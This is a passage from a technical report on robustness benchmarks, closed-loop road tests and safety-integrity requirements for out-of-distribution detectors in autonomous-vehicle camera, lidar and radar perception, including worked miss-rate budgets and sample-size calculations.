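For example, in MultiCorrupt, the network CMT has a clean NDS of 72.90 and keeps 80.6% of it in fog, so it averages 58.76. The baseline, BEVFusion, has a clean NDS of 71.44 and keeps 75.2%, so it averages 53.72. CMT's relative score is 58.76 / 53.72 − 1, or about 0.094, which means it scores about 9.4% higher than the baseline in fog.

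These averages can hide the severity at which performance drops sharply, which is what an engineer most needs to know. Suppose two networks both score 70 on clean data. One scores 56 at every severity, and the other scores 68, 66 and 34. Both have an RA of 0.80, but the second loses little at the first two severities and about half its score at the third. In MSC-Bench, the detectors' scores similarly stayed stable in fog with 300 and 150 metres of visibility and dropped sharply at 50 metres. The benchmark has no measurement between 150 and 50 metres, so an engineer cannot tell where the drop begins.

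Missed objects also lower NDS less than mAP, because mAP makes up only half of NDS. BEVFusion's clean mAP is 68.7 and its NDS is 71.4, so the other half, which measures box accuracy, must be about 74. If a perturbation cut mAP to 40 but the remaining boxes were as accurate as before, NDS would be 57. The network would keep 80% of its NDS but only 58% of its mAP. For a function that must not overlook pedestrians, mAP or recall is the better basis for the ratio.

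A ratio can also make a weak network look robust. Liu and colleagues tested four networks that draw road maps from sensor data. MapTR had the lowest clean score, 62.5, but kept the largest share of it under perturbation, 55.9%, while HIMap had the highest clean score, 74.3, and kept the smallest share, 50.3%. Although HIMap was less robust by this ratio, it still gave better maps under perturbation, averaging about 37 compared with about 35 for MapTR.

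### Single and simultaneous failures

Beemelmanns and colleagues tested five networks that fuse lidar and camera data, all with published weights. The table lists the ten corruptions they used, with the lowest and highest RA among the five networks for each.

| Corruption | Sensor | Setting at levels 1, 2, 3 | Share of NDS kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Camera | Added brightness 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 94–99% |
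| Darkness | Camera | Rising noise | 93–99% |
| Missing camera frames | Camera | 20%, 40%, 60% dropped | 84–99% |
| Random loss of points | Lidar | 70%, 80%, 90% dropped | 85–93% |
| Lost beams | Lidar | 16, 8, 4 of 32 left | 63–79% |
| Motion blur | Both | Rising jitter | 83–87% |
| Snow | Both | 5, 35, 70 mm per hour | 75–83% |
| Timing error | Both | 20%, 40%, 60% chance of a frozen frame | 74–79% |
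| Misalignment | Both | 1°, 2°, 3° in 20%, 40%, 60% of data | 69–81% |
| Fog | Both | Visibility 300, 150, 50 m | 58–81% |

Perturbing the cameras alone reduced these networks' performance only slightly, since they can still locate objects by lidar. Darkness could still impair perception in a car that has only cameras.

The number of missing lidar points is a poor guide to how much performance drops. Losing beams reduced performance much more than deleting points at random, even though it removes about 71% of the points, if all beams return equally many, while random deletion removes 80% on average. Random deletion usually leaves a few points on every part of an object, whereas lost beams leave wide horizontal gaps that can be large enough to contain a distant pedestrian.

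*Hi-ALPS* (Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari, 2025) grades lidar perturbations on five levels, by which of an object's points they alter and how. Level 1 nudges random points in random directions, level 2 pulls random points towards the object's centre, and level 3 pulls in the outermost points. Level 4 adds or deletes random points, and level 5 does the same along the outline. The paper tests six lidar detectors on KITTI, another driving dataset. With half of each object's points altered, level 1 had no significant effect, but mAP fell to about 75% of its clean value at level 2 and below 50% at level 5. Pedestrians were the most vulnerable class because they return the fewest points. With only a quarter of the points altered, the loss no longer grew steadily with the level, so the levels are a rough order of difficulty at best.

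How a network combines its sensors seems to matter as well. CMT, whose developers trained it with one sensor randomly missing, had the highest mean RA in MultiCorrupt, 0.865. TransFusion, which takes its initial guesses about objects from lidar points alone, did worst of the five with lost beams and with misalignment. DeepInteraction, which mixes the two sensors' data early, did worst in fog. Beemelmanns and colleagues attribute these results to those design choices, but they did not retrain any network with a single choice changed, so another difference between the networks could be responsible.

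Liu and colleagues added combinations of independent failures. MSC-Bench has ten single corruptions and six pairs, each of which joins a camera fault to a lidar fault. They ran six fusion detectors and the four map networks on it. Among the detectors, three faults had minimal effects when they occurred alone:

- losing two, four or five of the six cameras
- losing a third to five-sixths of the camera frames
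- losing 75% to 95% of certain lidar echoes

Performance fell substantially when a camera fault coincided with the missing echoes. Losing lidar beams hurt performance even with all cameras working, and hurt it more with a camera fault. Snow reduced the map networks' mAP the most, from 62–75 to 19–24.

The reason is presumably redundancy. While one sensor works, the network can do without much of what the other provides, but a second fault removes the substitute. A monitor that measures only output quality would not detect the first fault, even though the system has lost its backup. An engineer should therefore not dismiss a perturbation because it reduces performance only slightly on its own. A dead camera may need an alarm, if only to signal to the system that it now depends on its lidar.

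The choice of corruptions affects even the ranking of the networks. BEVFusion kept 83% of its score in MultiCorrupt and DeepInteraction kept 79.5%, but in MSC-Bench DeepInteraction did better, keeping 59% to BEVFusion's 55%. The benchmarks share five corruptions with identical settings. If BEVFusion did equally well on those five in both benchmarks, it kept only about 45% of its score on the other eleven in MSC-Bench. A particular vehicle will meet these conditions in different proportions from either benchmark, so the scores for individual corruptions are more useful than the averages.

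Recent papers still report progress on the older benchmarks, but two scores on the same benchmark are not necessarily comparable. *MambaFusion* (2026) reports an average mAP of 68.5 on nuScenes-C against 74.9 on clean data, a loss of about 9%. It counts 20 types of corruption, while *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) uses 21 of the original 27. *Repair Before You Fuse* also compares its own results at severity 2 with other networks' averages over all five severities.

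### Tests with radar

Radar has no benchmark as established as these, and recent papers define their own tests. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025) deletes a chosen percentage of the points from one radar, or shifts every point by random noise. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds ghost points or removes real ones, and gives severity as a percentage of the original number of points.

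*Selection, Not Fusion* (2026) applies a similar protocol to two networks that use both camera and radar data to estimate distance. The table gives the increase in each network's average distance error.

| Radar input | SemoDepth | FusionMamba |
|---|---|---|
| 10% false points added | +0.1% | +1.7% |
| 50% false points added | +0.4% | +8.1% |
| No radar at all | +3.3% | +155% |

SemoDepth appears far more robust, but it also gains little from radar. Its error is 1.28 metres with a perfect radar signal and 1.33 metres without radar, which is close to the 1.31 metres of a version trained without radar in its main processing step. A network that barely uses a sensor is almost immune to that sensor's faults, so anyone reading a high robustness score should check how much the sensor contributes on clean data, particularly if the safety argument relies on that sensor as a backup.

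All three tests edit the finished list of radar points. Deleting points at random removes fewer weak echoes, such as those from pedestrians, than real interference would if it removed the same number of points. Such a test therefore probably understates the danger to pedestrians.

### Synthetic severity and real weather

Most of these scores depend on simulated weather, and few studies have compared it with real weather. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *S2R-Bench*, drove a car with a camera, a lidar and two radars through snow, fog and glare around Beijing. They trained networks on clear-weather recordings and tested them on the real bad-weather recordings and on simulations from several toolkits, including those of MultiCorrupt, KITTI-C and Robo3D. The table shows the average precision for cars. Each range covers the toolkits that alter that sensor.

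| Sensor and condition | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Camera, light snow | 25.2 | 21.8–31.4 |
| Camera, fog | 7.9 | 22.7–30.6 |
| Lidar, moderate snow | 58.2 | 18.6–33.2 |
| Lidar, fog | 37.6 | 24.4 |
| Radar (Arbe), fog | 9.0 | 28.6 |

Simulated fog looks much too mild for the camera and too harsh for the lidar, but the real and simulated data come from different drives, which seems to matter a great deal. Fog hardly affects radar, yet the radar network scored only 9.0 on the foggy drives, compared with 44.1 in moderate snow. The cars on the foggy drives were probably harder to detect for reasons unrelated to fog, such as their distance.

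The figures therefore cannot be used to correct a simulator, but they do show that a test in "level 2 fog" does not reliably predict what a network will do in real fog. The error can even go in opposite directions for two sensors on the same vehicle, which would distort any decision about which one to trust.

### From recorded data to a moving car

Benchmarks also run on recordings, which do not change in response to the network's mistakes. If the network steers slightly wrong in one frame, the next frame still shows the view from the correct path. On the road, the error changes the view, and later errors can add to the first one.

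In their 2026 study, Lambertenghi and colleagues measured how much difference this makes. They tested their 72 camera and lidar perturbations on recorded data, on a car's own computer, and in that car on a public street. The car, a Volkswagen Passat with five cameras and three lidars, ran two driving systems. One uses a neural network to turn each camera image directly into a steering command. The other removes the ground from the lidar points, groups the remaining points into clusters, puts a box around each cluster, and plans a path around the boxes. The lidar system finds objects by geometry, so its results may not carry over to neural detectors.

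For the offline test, they recorded 128 seconds of driving, applied every perturbation at every severity, and compared the outputs with those on the unperturbed recording. They measured the squared difference in steering for the camera system and the share of the original detections that remained for the lidar system. Only eight camera perturbations had a mean squared error above 1.0 when averaged over the severities, but nearly all the camera perturbations changed the steering command by more than a sixth of a turn of the wheel in at least one frame. Nearly half of the lidar perturbations removed at most 10% of the detections.

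They then replayed the recording on the car's computer to find out which perturbations could run live. A camera perturbation had to finish within 33 milliseconds per image and a lidar perturbation within 200 milliseconds per point cloud. The full lidar simulations of fog, rain and snow were all too slow, with one taking about 36 seconds per point cloud, which left only the fast approximations. The simulation of fog in camera images was also too slow, so the road test did not include it.

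In the road tests, the car drove at 20 km/h along a street with curves, parked cars and no lane markings. The team started each perturbation at its highest severity and tried lower ones only after a failure. The table shows some of the lidar results in order of offline loss.

| Lidar perturbation | Detections kept offline, average | Lowest severity | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowed field of view | 38% | Passed | Collision | Collision |
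| Random thinning | 74% | Not driven | Not driven | Passed |
| Lost beams | 75% | Passed | Collision | Collision |
| Fog (approximation) | 77% | Collision | Collision | Collision |
| Misalignment | 84% | Collision | Collision | Turned too little |
| Rain (approximation) | 91% | Turned too little | Collision | Collision |
| Missing regions (cutout) | 94% | Not driven | Not driven | Passed |
| Impulse noise | 96% | Collision | Turned too little | Collision |

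Random thinning, lost beams and fog produce almost the same offline results. On the road, the car completed the route with thinning at the highest severity, collided in two of three runs with lost beams, and collided in every run with simulated fog. Impulse noise left the detections almost intact but caused a failure at every severity.

In the camera results, too, a larger average error did not always mean worse driving. JPEG compression had an average error of 0.35, and the car turned too sharply at the three highest severities. Simulated raindrops had an average error of 0.80, but the car passed at the highest severity.

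Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that timing explains many of the lidar failures. Parked vehicles briefly vanished from the detections and reappeared, which could prevent the planner from settling on a path. An average does not distinguish scattered misses from consecutive ones. The recording contained five point clouds per second, and at 20 km/h a car covers about 1.1 metres between two of them. The planner can probably cope if the car misses an obstacle in ten clouds spread over a minute, but if the ten clouds are consecutive, the car drives about 11 metres towards the obstacle without detecting it. The offline measure also ignores false objects, including any phantom obstacles that noise created in the car's path.

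Failures also depended on location. Camera failures clustered in five spots, three of them in the central part of the route, and most lidar failures were collisions near one spot early in the route. The same loss of detections might have had no consequence on an empty, straight road.

The team computed rank correlations, which are 1 if two measures put the perturbations in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation between offline steering error and the failure rate on the road was 0.56. For lidar, the correlation between lost detections and failure rate was 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.61). Offline tests thus give some information about driving, but too little to identify the worst perturbations. None of the five camera settings with the largest offline error was among the top five for failures, but many settings probably tied for the highest failure rate,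 so this result is weaker evidence than it seems.

Some of the mismatch is probably due to chance, since the team made 119 runs on the road, roughly one per perturbation and severity, and the outcome of a single run can vary. A second method of thinning the point cloud kept 97% of the detections and led to two collisions, while the harsher method in the table led to none. This does not show that random thinning is safe. The study also covers only one street, one car and one low speed. Its general result is better supported than any single row of the table because it appears in two very different driving systems.

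In the same study, simulated raindrops also appeared to understate the effect of real ones. Before fine-tuning on perturbed images, the camera network failed all three runs with real raindrops, completing between 35% and 61% of the route. It had passed with simulated raindrops at the highest severity level. The route with real drops was longer, so the comparison is not exact, but a test plan based on the simulation would have given raindrops low priority.

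### Ranking perturbations by their effect on the task

An engineer choosing a detector should therefore rank perturbations by how they affect the driving task. This requires a definition of failure in terms of the task. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, give a simple one for a car approaching a stop sign. The distance it needs to stop, in metres, is

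d = s·r / 3.6 + s² / (250·f)

where s is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction between tyre and road. At 48 km/h with a reaction time of one second, d is about 26 metres on dry asphalt (f = 0.75) and 51 metres on wet asphalt (f = 0.25). Perception is good enough if the car recognises the sign, with sufficient confidence, before it comes closer than d.

Suppose a dirty lens and a rain shower each reduce the distance at which a network recognises the sign from 80 metres to 40. A benchmark would give them the same score. The car with the dirty lens still stops in time on a dry road, but the car in the rain needs 51 metres to stop and overshoots. In Vassilev and colleagues' simulations, fog and a low sun harmed recognition most, and performance dropped further when the sign was partly hidden in bad weather.

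Offline benchmarks are useful for a first pass because they need few resources and can cover hundreds of settings. A large offline loss is a good reason to test a perturbation further, but a small one does not justify dropping it, particularly if the perturbation makes objects flicker, adds false ones or shifts their positions. Perturbations with these effects need a closed-loop test, in which the system's output determines what it perceives next. The test can take place in a simulator, on a test track, or on the road at low speed with a safety driver. Each setting needs several runs to separate the perturbation's effect from chance.

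The resulting order can differ considerably from the benchmark's. Misalignment ranks high for the lidar system in the Passat because the car failed at every severity, although 84% of the detections remained. Misalignment barely shows in the statistics of the raw signal, so for this system a check that compares sensors with each other deserves priority over another statistical test of the point cloud.

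Closed-loop tests also indicate the severity at which the alarm should start. MultiCorrupt's beam reduction, which Lambertenghi and colleagues adopted, leaves 16, 8 or 4 of 32 beams. The Passat completed the route at 16 beams and collided at 8 and 4. On this evidence, a detector for that car should raise an alarm before the number of beams falls to 8, but an alarm at 16 would interrupt a system that still drives correctly. At higher speed, the car needs to detect obstacles from farther away, where fewer beams hit them, so the alarm would have to start at a higher beam count.

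For weather, the engineer has to express this limit in a quantity measurable outside the simulator, such as metres of visibility or millimetres of snow per hour. The engineer can then use recordings from real fog or snow to check whether the network fails at about the same point. Until such recordings exist, the alarm should start at a milder severity than the simulated limit, even though this will cause some false alarms.

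## What a safety integrity level demands of a detector

Once engineers know at what severity the alarm should start, they have to decide how often it may fail. The limit depends on the safety integrity level (SIL) of the function. The general standard for these levels is IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems in any industry and serves as the basis for more specialised standards. It has four levels, of which SIL 4 is the strictest. A poster by PR electronics, a maker of industrial instruments, lists the failure limits for each level:

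| Level | Probability of failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The two columns apply to different modes of use. HSE, the British workplace safety regulator, classes a function as low demand if it has to act at most once a year, as may be the case for an emergency valve in a chemical plant. The limit for such a function is on the probability that it fails when needed. For functions that act more often, or all the time, the limit is on dangerous failures per hour. A car's perception works all the time, so the right-hand column applies to it.

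Besides meeting the failure limit, the hardware must tolerate faults, and the developers must use methods strict enough to prevent design errors, according to a guide from ABB, which makes industrial control systems. Under one of the routes in IEC 61508 that PR electronics summarises, a continuously operating SIL 2 function must tolerate any single hardware fault. A perception function that runs on one computer therefore cannot reach SIL 2 by that route, however accurate its network is.

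Road vehicles have their own standard, ISO 26262, with automotive levels (ASILs) from A to D, D being the strictest. Engineers rate each hazard on three scales, which Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, sets out:

- severity, from S1 (light or moderate injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries that the victim may not survive)
- exposure to the situation in which the hazard can arise, from E1 (very low probability) to E4 (high probability)
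- controllability, from C1 (simple to control) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control)

The standard assigns a level to each combination in a table, but adding the three numbers gives the same result. A sum of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A, while a lower sum requires no ASIL. Suppose a car's network misses a pedestrian in city traffic, with severity S3 and exposure E4. If an attentive driver can normally brake in time (C2), the sum is 9 and the hazard is ASIL C. In a car without a driver, nobody can intervene (C3), so the sum is 10 and the hazard is ASIL D. Lohn expects automation to raise the ASIL of other functions for the same reason.

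### Random failures and network errors

The failure rates in these standards concern random hardware failures. A memory chip, for example, wears out at an unpredictable time, but its manufacturer can estimate the failure rate by observing many identical chips. Lohn puts the ISO 26262 limits for hardware at roughly 10⁻⁸ failures per hour for ASIL D and 10⁻⁷ for B and C. The standard sets no failure rate for software, as Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems*. It instead prescribes development and testing methods, with stricter ones for higher ASILs.

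Every copy of a network produces essentially the same output for the same image, so its errors are not random in the way that hardware failures are. A foggy scene that makes one car miss a pedestrian would make every car in the fleet miss that pedestrian. The randomness comes mainly from which scenes a car encounters. An error rate per hour therefore describes a network together with a particular mix of roads and weather, and it changes if the operator moves the car from a desert city to a foggy coast.

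Comparing a network's error rate with a SIL is therefore an analogy, though a useful one, because a missed pedestrian is in equal danger whether a chip or a network caused the miss. But an engineer who shows that a network fails less than once in a million hours has not shown that it meets SIL 2. A draft of the next edition of IEC 61508, which the British standards body BSI put out for comment, similarly distinguishes hardware from AI software. It divides AI software into three classes, according to how well existing methods can establish that the software is safe, and allows engineers to apply SILs to the hardware that runs any of them. It covers the software itself only if the software is in the first class or, with additional requirements, the second.

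### Standards for performance limits

A pedestrian missed in fog usually results from limited performance, so ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), applies. Engineers look for triggering conditions, such as fog, that turn a performance limit into a hazard. They define acceptance criteria for the risk instead of assigning an ASIL, as Scholz and colleagues note. For example, a manufacturer might decide that missed pedestrians in fog may cause at most one collision per million hours of driving.

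ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adds guidance on risks specific to AI, such as gaps in the training data. Scholz and colleagues list OOD detection among the verification methods it adds. But it covers machine learning in general and leaves out the details of deep neural networks, so it is unlikely to settle which detector to use.

Committees are now revising most of these standards. In December 2026, their status is as follows:

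- IEC 61508: The second edition, from 2010, is still in force. Voting on the third edition of the general requirements, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), closed on 13 November. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date of publication.
- ISO 26262: The 2018 edition is current, and the German standards body DIN lists a revision at the working-draft stage.
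- ISO 21448: The 2022 edition is current. ISO began studying a working draft of the second edition in July 2026.
- ISO/PAS 8800: The 2024 edition is current. "PAS" stands for publicly available specification, which ranks below a full International Standard. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026. In October, it registered a full standard on the subject, ISO 8800, whose second part is ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*.
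- ISO/IEC TS 22440: This specification will set requirements for AI in safety functions across industries. The comment period on the draft of its third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, closed in April 2026, and DIN still listed the first part as a project in May. It builds on a technical report that ISO/IEC published in 2024.
- EASA guidance: The European aviation regulator published the second issue of its machine-learning guidance in 2024 as a concept paper, which is not binding. Applicants should ask EASA whether a later version or a binding rule applies to them.

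ISO only started work on a report on measuring the safety of AI in road vehicles in June 2026, according to DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. For now, engineers have to work out for themselves how many misses they can allow a detector.

### A miss-rate budget for fog

The calculation starts from the harm that the detector should prevent. For a safety function that acts on demand, the permitted probability of failure is the tolerable hazard rate divided by the rate of demands, as Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* explains. An OOD detector faces a demand when a perturbation makes perception fail dangerously. The hazard rate h is then

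h = λ · p · q

where λ is the number of perturbation episodes per hour and p the probability that perception fails dangerously during an episode. The last factor, q, is the probability that the system then fails to prevent the harm, either because the detector misses the failure or because the response to the alarm does not work.

Suppose a car meets dense fog once in 100 hours of driving, so λ = 0.01, and its network fails dangerously in 3% of these episodes, so p = 0.03. Both figures are illustrative. Dangerous failures then occur 0.01 × 0.03 = 3×10⁻⁴ times per hour, or once in about 3,300 hours. If the target is a hazard rate of at most 10⁻⁶ per hour, the upper limit of SIL 2, then

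q = 10⁻⁶ / (3×10⁻⁴) = 1/300

so the detector and the response together may fail in one of 300 cases. Now take a detector that catches 95% of the dangerous failures and misses 5%. Even with a response that always works, the hazard rate is 3×10⁻⁴ × 0.05 = 1.5×10⁻⁵ per hour, which is outside even SIL 1. The detector still prevents 19 out of 20 hazards, but this car needs it to prevent 299 out of 300.

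An engineer who looks only at the per-demand column of IEC 61508 could miss this problem, because a 5% probability of failure per demand falls within SIL 1 there. Whether that is good enough depends on how often demands arise, and in this example they arise too often.

Part of q has to cover failures in the car's response to an alarm. If the car's attempt to slow down or stop fails after one alarm in 500, the detector may miss only about one failure in 750. The target of 10⁻⁶ per hour also has to cover causes other than fog. If it is split equally among ten perturbations, the limit for fog is 10⁻⁷ per hour, and q falls to 1 in 3,000. Errors on familiar inputs, which an OOD detector does little about, also take up part of the target.

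Reducing λ or p relaxes the demand on the detector. The operator could keep the car off the road when the forecast includes fog, or the developers could train the network on foggy images. If either measure cut its factor to a tenth, the system could fail in one of 30 cases. But both factors are hard to estimate. Closed-loop tests like those of Lambertenghi and colleagues, with about one run per setting, give only a rough estimate of p. If p is really 0.1 instead of 0.03, the hazard rate with a detector that just meets its budget will be more than three times the permitted rate.

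The miss rate in the budget is for perception failures in fog (12% in the earlier 200-frame example), not for fog itself (20%). Testers should also count late alarms as misses. A car that needs 51 metres to stop on a wet road gains too little from an alarm raised when the pedestrian is 40 metres away.

### Sample sizes for proof

To verify a limit of 1 in 300, testers need fog episodes in which perception fails dangerously, and they must record whether the system prevents the harm in each. A system with failure probability q has a (1 − q)ⁿ chance of completing n independent episodes without a failure. If testers observe no failures, they can claim with 95% confidence that q is below 1/300, provided a system with q = 1/300 would have had at most a 5% chance of the same result. This takes about 3/q episodes, or 900.

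| Target per hour | Upper limit of | Permitted q for fog | Episodes without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | SIL 1 | 1 in 30 | 90 |
| 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2 | 1 in 300 | 900 |
| 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3 | 1 in 3,000 | 9,000 |
| 10⁻⁸ | SIL 4 | 1 in 30,000 | 90,000 |

A single failure raises the requirement for SIL 2 from 900 episodes to about 1,420. A system that only just meets the limit has a 5% chance of completing 900 episodes without a failure, while a system with q = 1/3,000 has a 74% chance. Developers therefore need a system several times better than the limit to have a good chance of proving that it complies.

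At the assumed rate, testers would need three million hours of ordinary driving to observe 900 dangerous failures. Showing a hazard rate of 10⁻⁶ directly would take just as long, without a single hazard in that time. The budget saves time only if testers can produce the dangerous episodes on purpose, for example with a dummy pedestrian in artificial fog. If the network fails in 3% of these episodes, they must stage 30,000 to obtain 900 failures. They could choose scenes in which the network fails more often, but those scenes may be unusually easy or hard for the detector.

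Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, object more generally that confidence calculations assume a random sample, which image datasets are not. Their makers typically decide which kinds of image to include, then collect whatever they can find of each kind. A dataset with a quota of foggy images might contain mostly light fog because few people drive in dense fog to take pictures. Collecting more images in the same way does not remove the bias. As evidence, Goldman and Tsotsos cite image classifiers that did much worse on new test sets, even though the makers of those sets had followed the original collection process.

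They recommend examining how a network reaches its decisions instead of measuring its accuracy. This may expose a detector that responds to the blue tint of simulated fog, for example, but it cannot establish a miss rate of 1 in 300. They also describe an exception that is more useful here, in which all the X-ray images taken in one hospital over a year can serve as a random sample for that hospital, provided the images change little from year to year. The closest equivalent for vehicles is a complete recording of everything a fleet encounters on its actual routes, rather than a selection of interesting scenes.

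### False alarms and correlated frames

At 30 frames per second, a camera produces 108,000 frames an hour. If the threshold accepts 95% of normal frames, the detector raises 5,400 false alarms an hour. To raise just one false alarm every ten hours, it could reject only about one normal frame in a million. Moving the threshold that far would increase the miss rate, which is already too high in the fog example.

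False alarms can be dangerous. Lohn lists some kinds of unwanted braking among the ASIL D hazards. Suppose the car brakes hard after each alarm, and one false braking in 1,000 causes a rear-end collision. To keep these collisions below 10⁻⁶ per hour, the car may brake falsely at most once in 1,000 hours, or once in 108 million frames at 30 frames per second. If the car slows down gently instead, far more false alarms are acceptable.

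A common remedy is to wait for several alarms in a row before reacting. If frames were independent, the chance of five consecutive false alarms would be 0.05⁵, or about 3×10⁻⁷, and the car would react falsely about once in 30 hours. But consecutive frames are nearly identical, so an unusual lorry that triggers the alarm in one frame will probably trigger it in the next hundred. The 5,400 alarms might then come from 54 such encounters, each lasting about three seconds. The car would be interrupted 54 times rather than 5,400, but waiting for five alarms in a row would prevent none of those interruptions.

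Correlation affects misses in the same way. Two detectors might both miss 5% of foggy frames. One misses a few scattered frames in every episode but always raises the alarm within a fraction of a second. The other catches every foggy frame in 95% of episodes and none in the other 5%. Only the first might meet a limit of 1 missed episode in 300. An engineer therefore cannot calculate the miss rate per episode from the rate per frame.

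For the same reason, 900 foggy frames do not provide the evidence of 900 episodes. If the results within an episode have correlation ρ, then m frames from it carry as much information about an average as

m / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

independent frames. With ρ = 0.5, 30 frames are worth about two, so 900 frames from 30 episodes are worth about 58. Whole episodes can be correlated too, for instance if the test cars all drive through the same fog bank or pass the same group of trees. Adding more cars does not make the results independent because they all run the same software. Lohn points out that human drivers differ from one another, which gives some protection against a whole fleet failing in the same way.

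### Requirements on the detector

The detector is a safety component, so it needs its own integrity level. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) proposes that the detector take over the level of the network it monitors. If the two are sufficiently independent, developers can treat the network as a component without a safety rating and apply the strict methods required by that level only to the detector.

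This works best for a monitor with simple rules and its own sensor, such as a visibility meter. A detector that reads the perception network's activations shares a camera, some calculations, and probably a computer with that network, so its independence is hard to establish. A high SIL or ASIL for the detector's software gives confidence that the program computes the score as specified, but the score may still be a poor indicator of perception failures, so the detector may miss many of them.

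Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors*, ask what the detector has to achieve. They note that many detectors are learned components, although they have to check another learned component and therefore need even more rigorous engineering. They state four safety requirements:

1. The detector accepts only inputs from within the operational domain that humans have specified.
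2. If the system reports that it is uncertain, its output counts as correct.
3. If the system is certain, its error rate is below a fixed limit ε.
4. If the network is uncertain, the detector rejects the input.

Only requirements 1 and 4 restrict the detector itself, and testers can check them separately. If the operational domain excludes fog, the detector must reject every foggy frame to meet requirement 1, even those in which the network finds the pedestrian. If the domain allows fog, the detector has to reject only the foggy frames on which the network is unreliable.

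Cheng and colleagues suggest that it may be enough to show that the network's error rate is below ε on the inputs that the detector accepts. In the example with 200 frames, the network is wrong on 60, or 30%. The detector accepts 115 frames, and the network is wrong on 15 of those, or 13%. They consider the error rate on accepted inputs more relevant to safety than calibration, which measures whether a network that reports 90% confidence is right 90% of the time. A perfectly calibrated network can still make far too many errors.

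However, the four requirements do not limit false alarms. A detector that rejects every input would satisfy them all, but the car would never move. Engineers therefore also have to set a maximum false alarm rate, as Hodge and colleagues advise.

Cheng and colleagues propose testing the requirements statistically, since nobody can check every possible input. They suggest using everything that a fleet records over an extended period, such as a year, as the population of inputs. A manufacturer could first sell the system as driver assistance, which people use in all conditions, and test it on the recordings before offering automated driving in a restricted domain. Such a population comes close to the complete record that Goldman and Tsotsos accept as a random sample. But Cheng and colleagues assume that the cameras work without error, so dirty lenses and dead pixels need separate tests.

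Testers also need a way to decide whether the network is certain about an input, because its own confidence score is unreliable. Cheng and colleagues suggest checking whether the output is correct and whether it stays the same after small random changes to the input. Both checks are necessary. A network that misses a pedestrian in fog may return the same empty scene for every slightly altered copy, so it would pass the consistency check despite being wrong.

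The last difficulty is specifying the operational domain. If engineers restrict a car to Munich, no ordinary OOD detector can tell from an image that the car is in another German city. Engineers should define the domain by features visible in an image, such as the weather. Satellite positioning can check the location, as in the ODD monitors of Dario and colleagues.

### When detection is not enough

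Cheng and colleagues' second requirement, that "uncertain" counts as a correct output, assumes the system can do something safe when it is uncertain. Lohn doubts this for highly automated systems. A driver-assistance system can hand control to the driver, but this isn't possible in a car with no steering wheel and a sleeping passenger. If something unfamiliar appears directly ahead, the car has to swerve or stay on course, and an alarm does not help it choose. Lohn concludes that OOD detection becomes less valuable as automation increases.

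Hodge and colleagues come to nearly the opposite conclusion. They call OOD detection crucial for highly autonomous systems because these work in less predictable environments and encounter more unfamiliar situations. Both positions can be true, since a system can need a warning more and have fewer ways to respond to it. How much a warning helps depends largely on how early it comes. Fog and lens dirt often appear well before a pedestrian does, so a driverless car can slow down and shorten its stopping distance. A splash of mud just before a crossing leaves no time for this, and an aircraft cannot stop in the air.

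Another response is to rely on a different sensor. ISO 26262 allows engineers to build an ASIL D function from two ASIL B components if they are sufficiently independent. Lohn accepts this approach but warns that once a system stops using its camera data, it depends on fewer components. Its safety then depends on how often this happens and whether the remaining sensors fail for the same reasons as the camera. Camera and lidar, for example, do not count as independent in fog, even if their hardware is separate.

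Lohn also argues that networks fail too often even on familiar inputs. At ten images per second, a limit of one failure in 1,000 hours allows one wrong image in 36 million, while the best image classifiers in 2020 were wrong on more than one in 100. This comparison overstates the problem for perception systems, because a car can combine several frames and a single wrong image rarely causes a crash. But combining frames is unlikely to close such a large gap, particularly since errors in consecutive frames are correlated.

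Since detection cannot remove all the risk, Lohn wants engineers to measure how well the network works on OOD inputs. Lohn tested five networks on 1,000 photographs, applying ten kinds of perturbation at ten levels. Accuracy often declined gradually, with no sharp cutoff. All five networks lost more accuracy when many small patches covered part of the image than when one large patch covered the same area. Scattered drops on a camera might therefore do more harm than a single patch of mud covering the same area.

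Lohn suggests sorting inputs into levels from in-distribution to very far OOD, estimating how often each level occurs, and setting a required performance for each. This fits the miss-rate budget well, because engineers can calculate λ · p · q for each level and add the results. Suppose the car in the fog example also meets light fog once every 20 hours, and its network fails dangerously in only 0.2% of those episodes. Light fog then causes 0.05 × 0.002 = 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures per hour. A detector that caught all dense fog but missed all light fog would prevent none of these failures, leaving the rate at 100 times the target of 10⁻⁶.

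## How detectors for camera images work

An out-of-distribution detector can use the image's pixels, the perception network's internal activations, or the network's final predictions. In each case, it computes a score for the image, and engineers set the alarm threshold using normal images held back from training.

### Limits on image statistics

The simplest detectors measure a few properties of the image and check whether each lies within its usual range. Dario and colleagues use brightness, saturation (the strength of the colours), the amount of edges, and entropy, which measures how evenly the pixels spread over the grey levels. If a share pᵢ of the pixels has grey level i, the entropy is

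H = −Σ pᵢ · log₂ pᵢ

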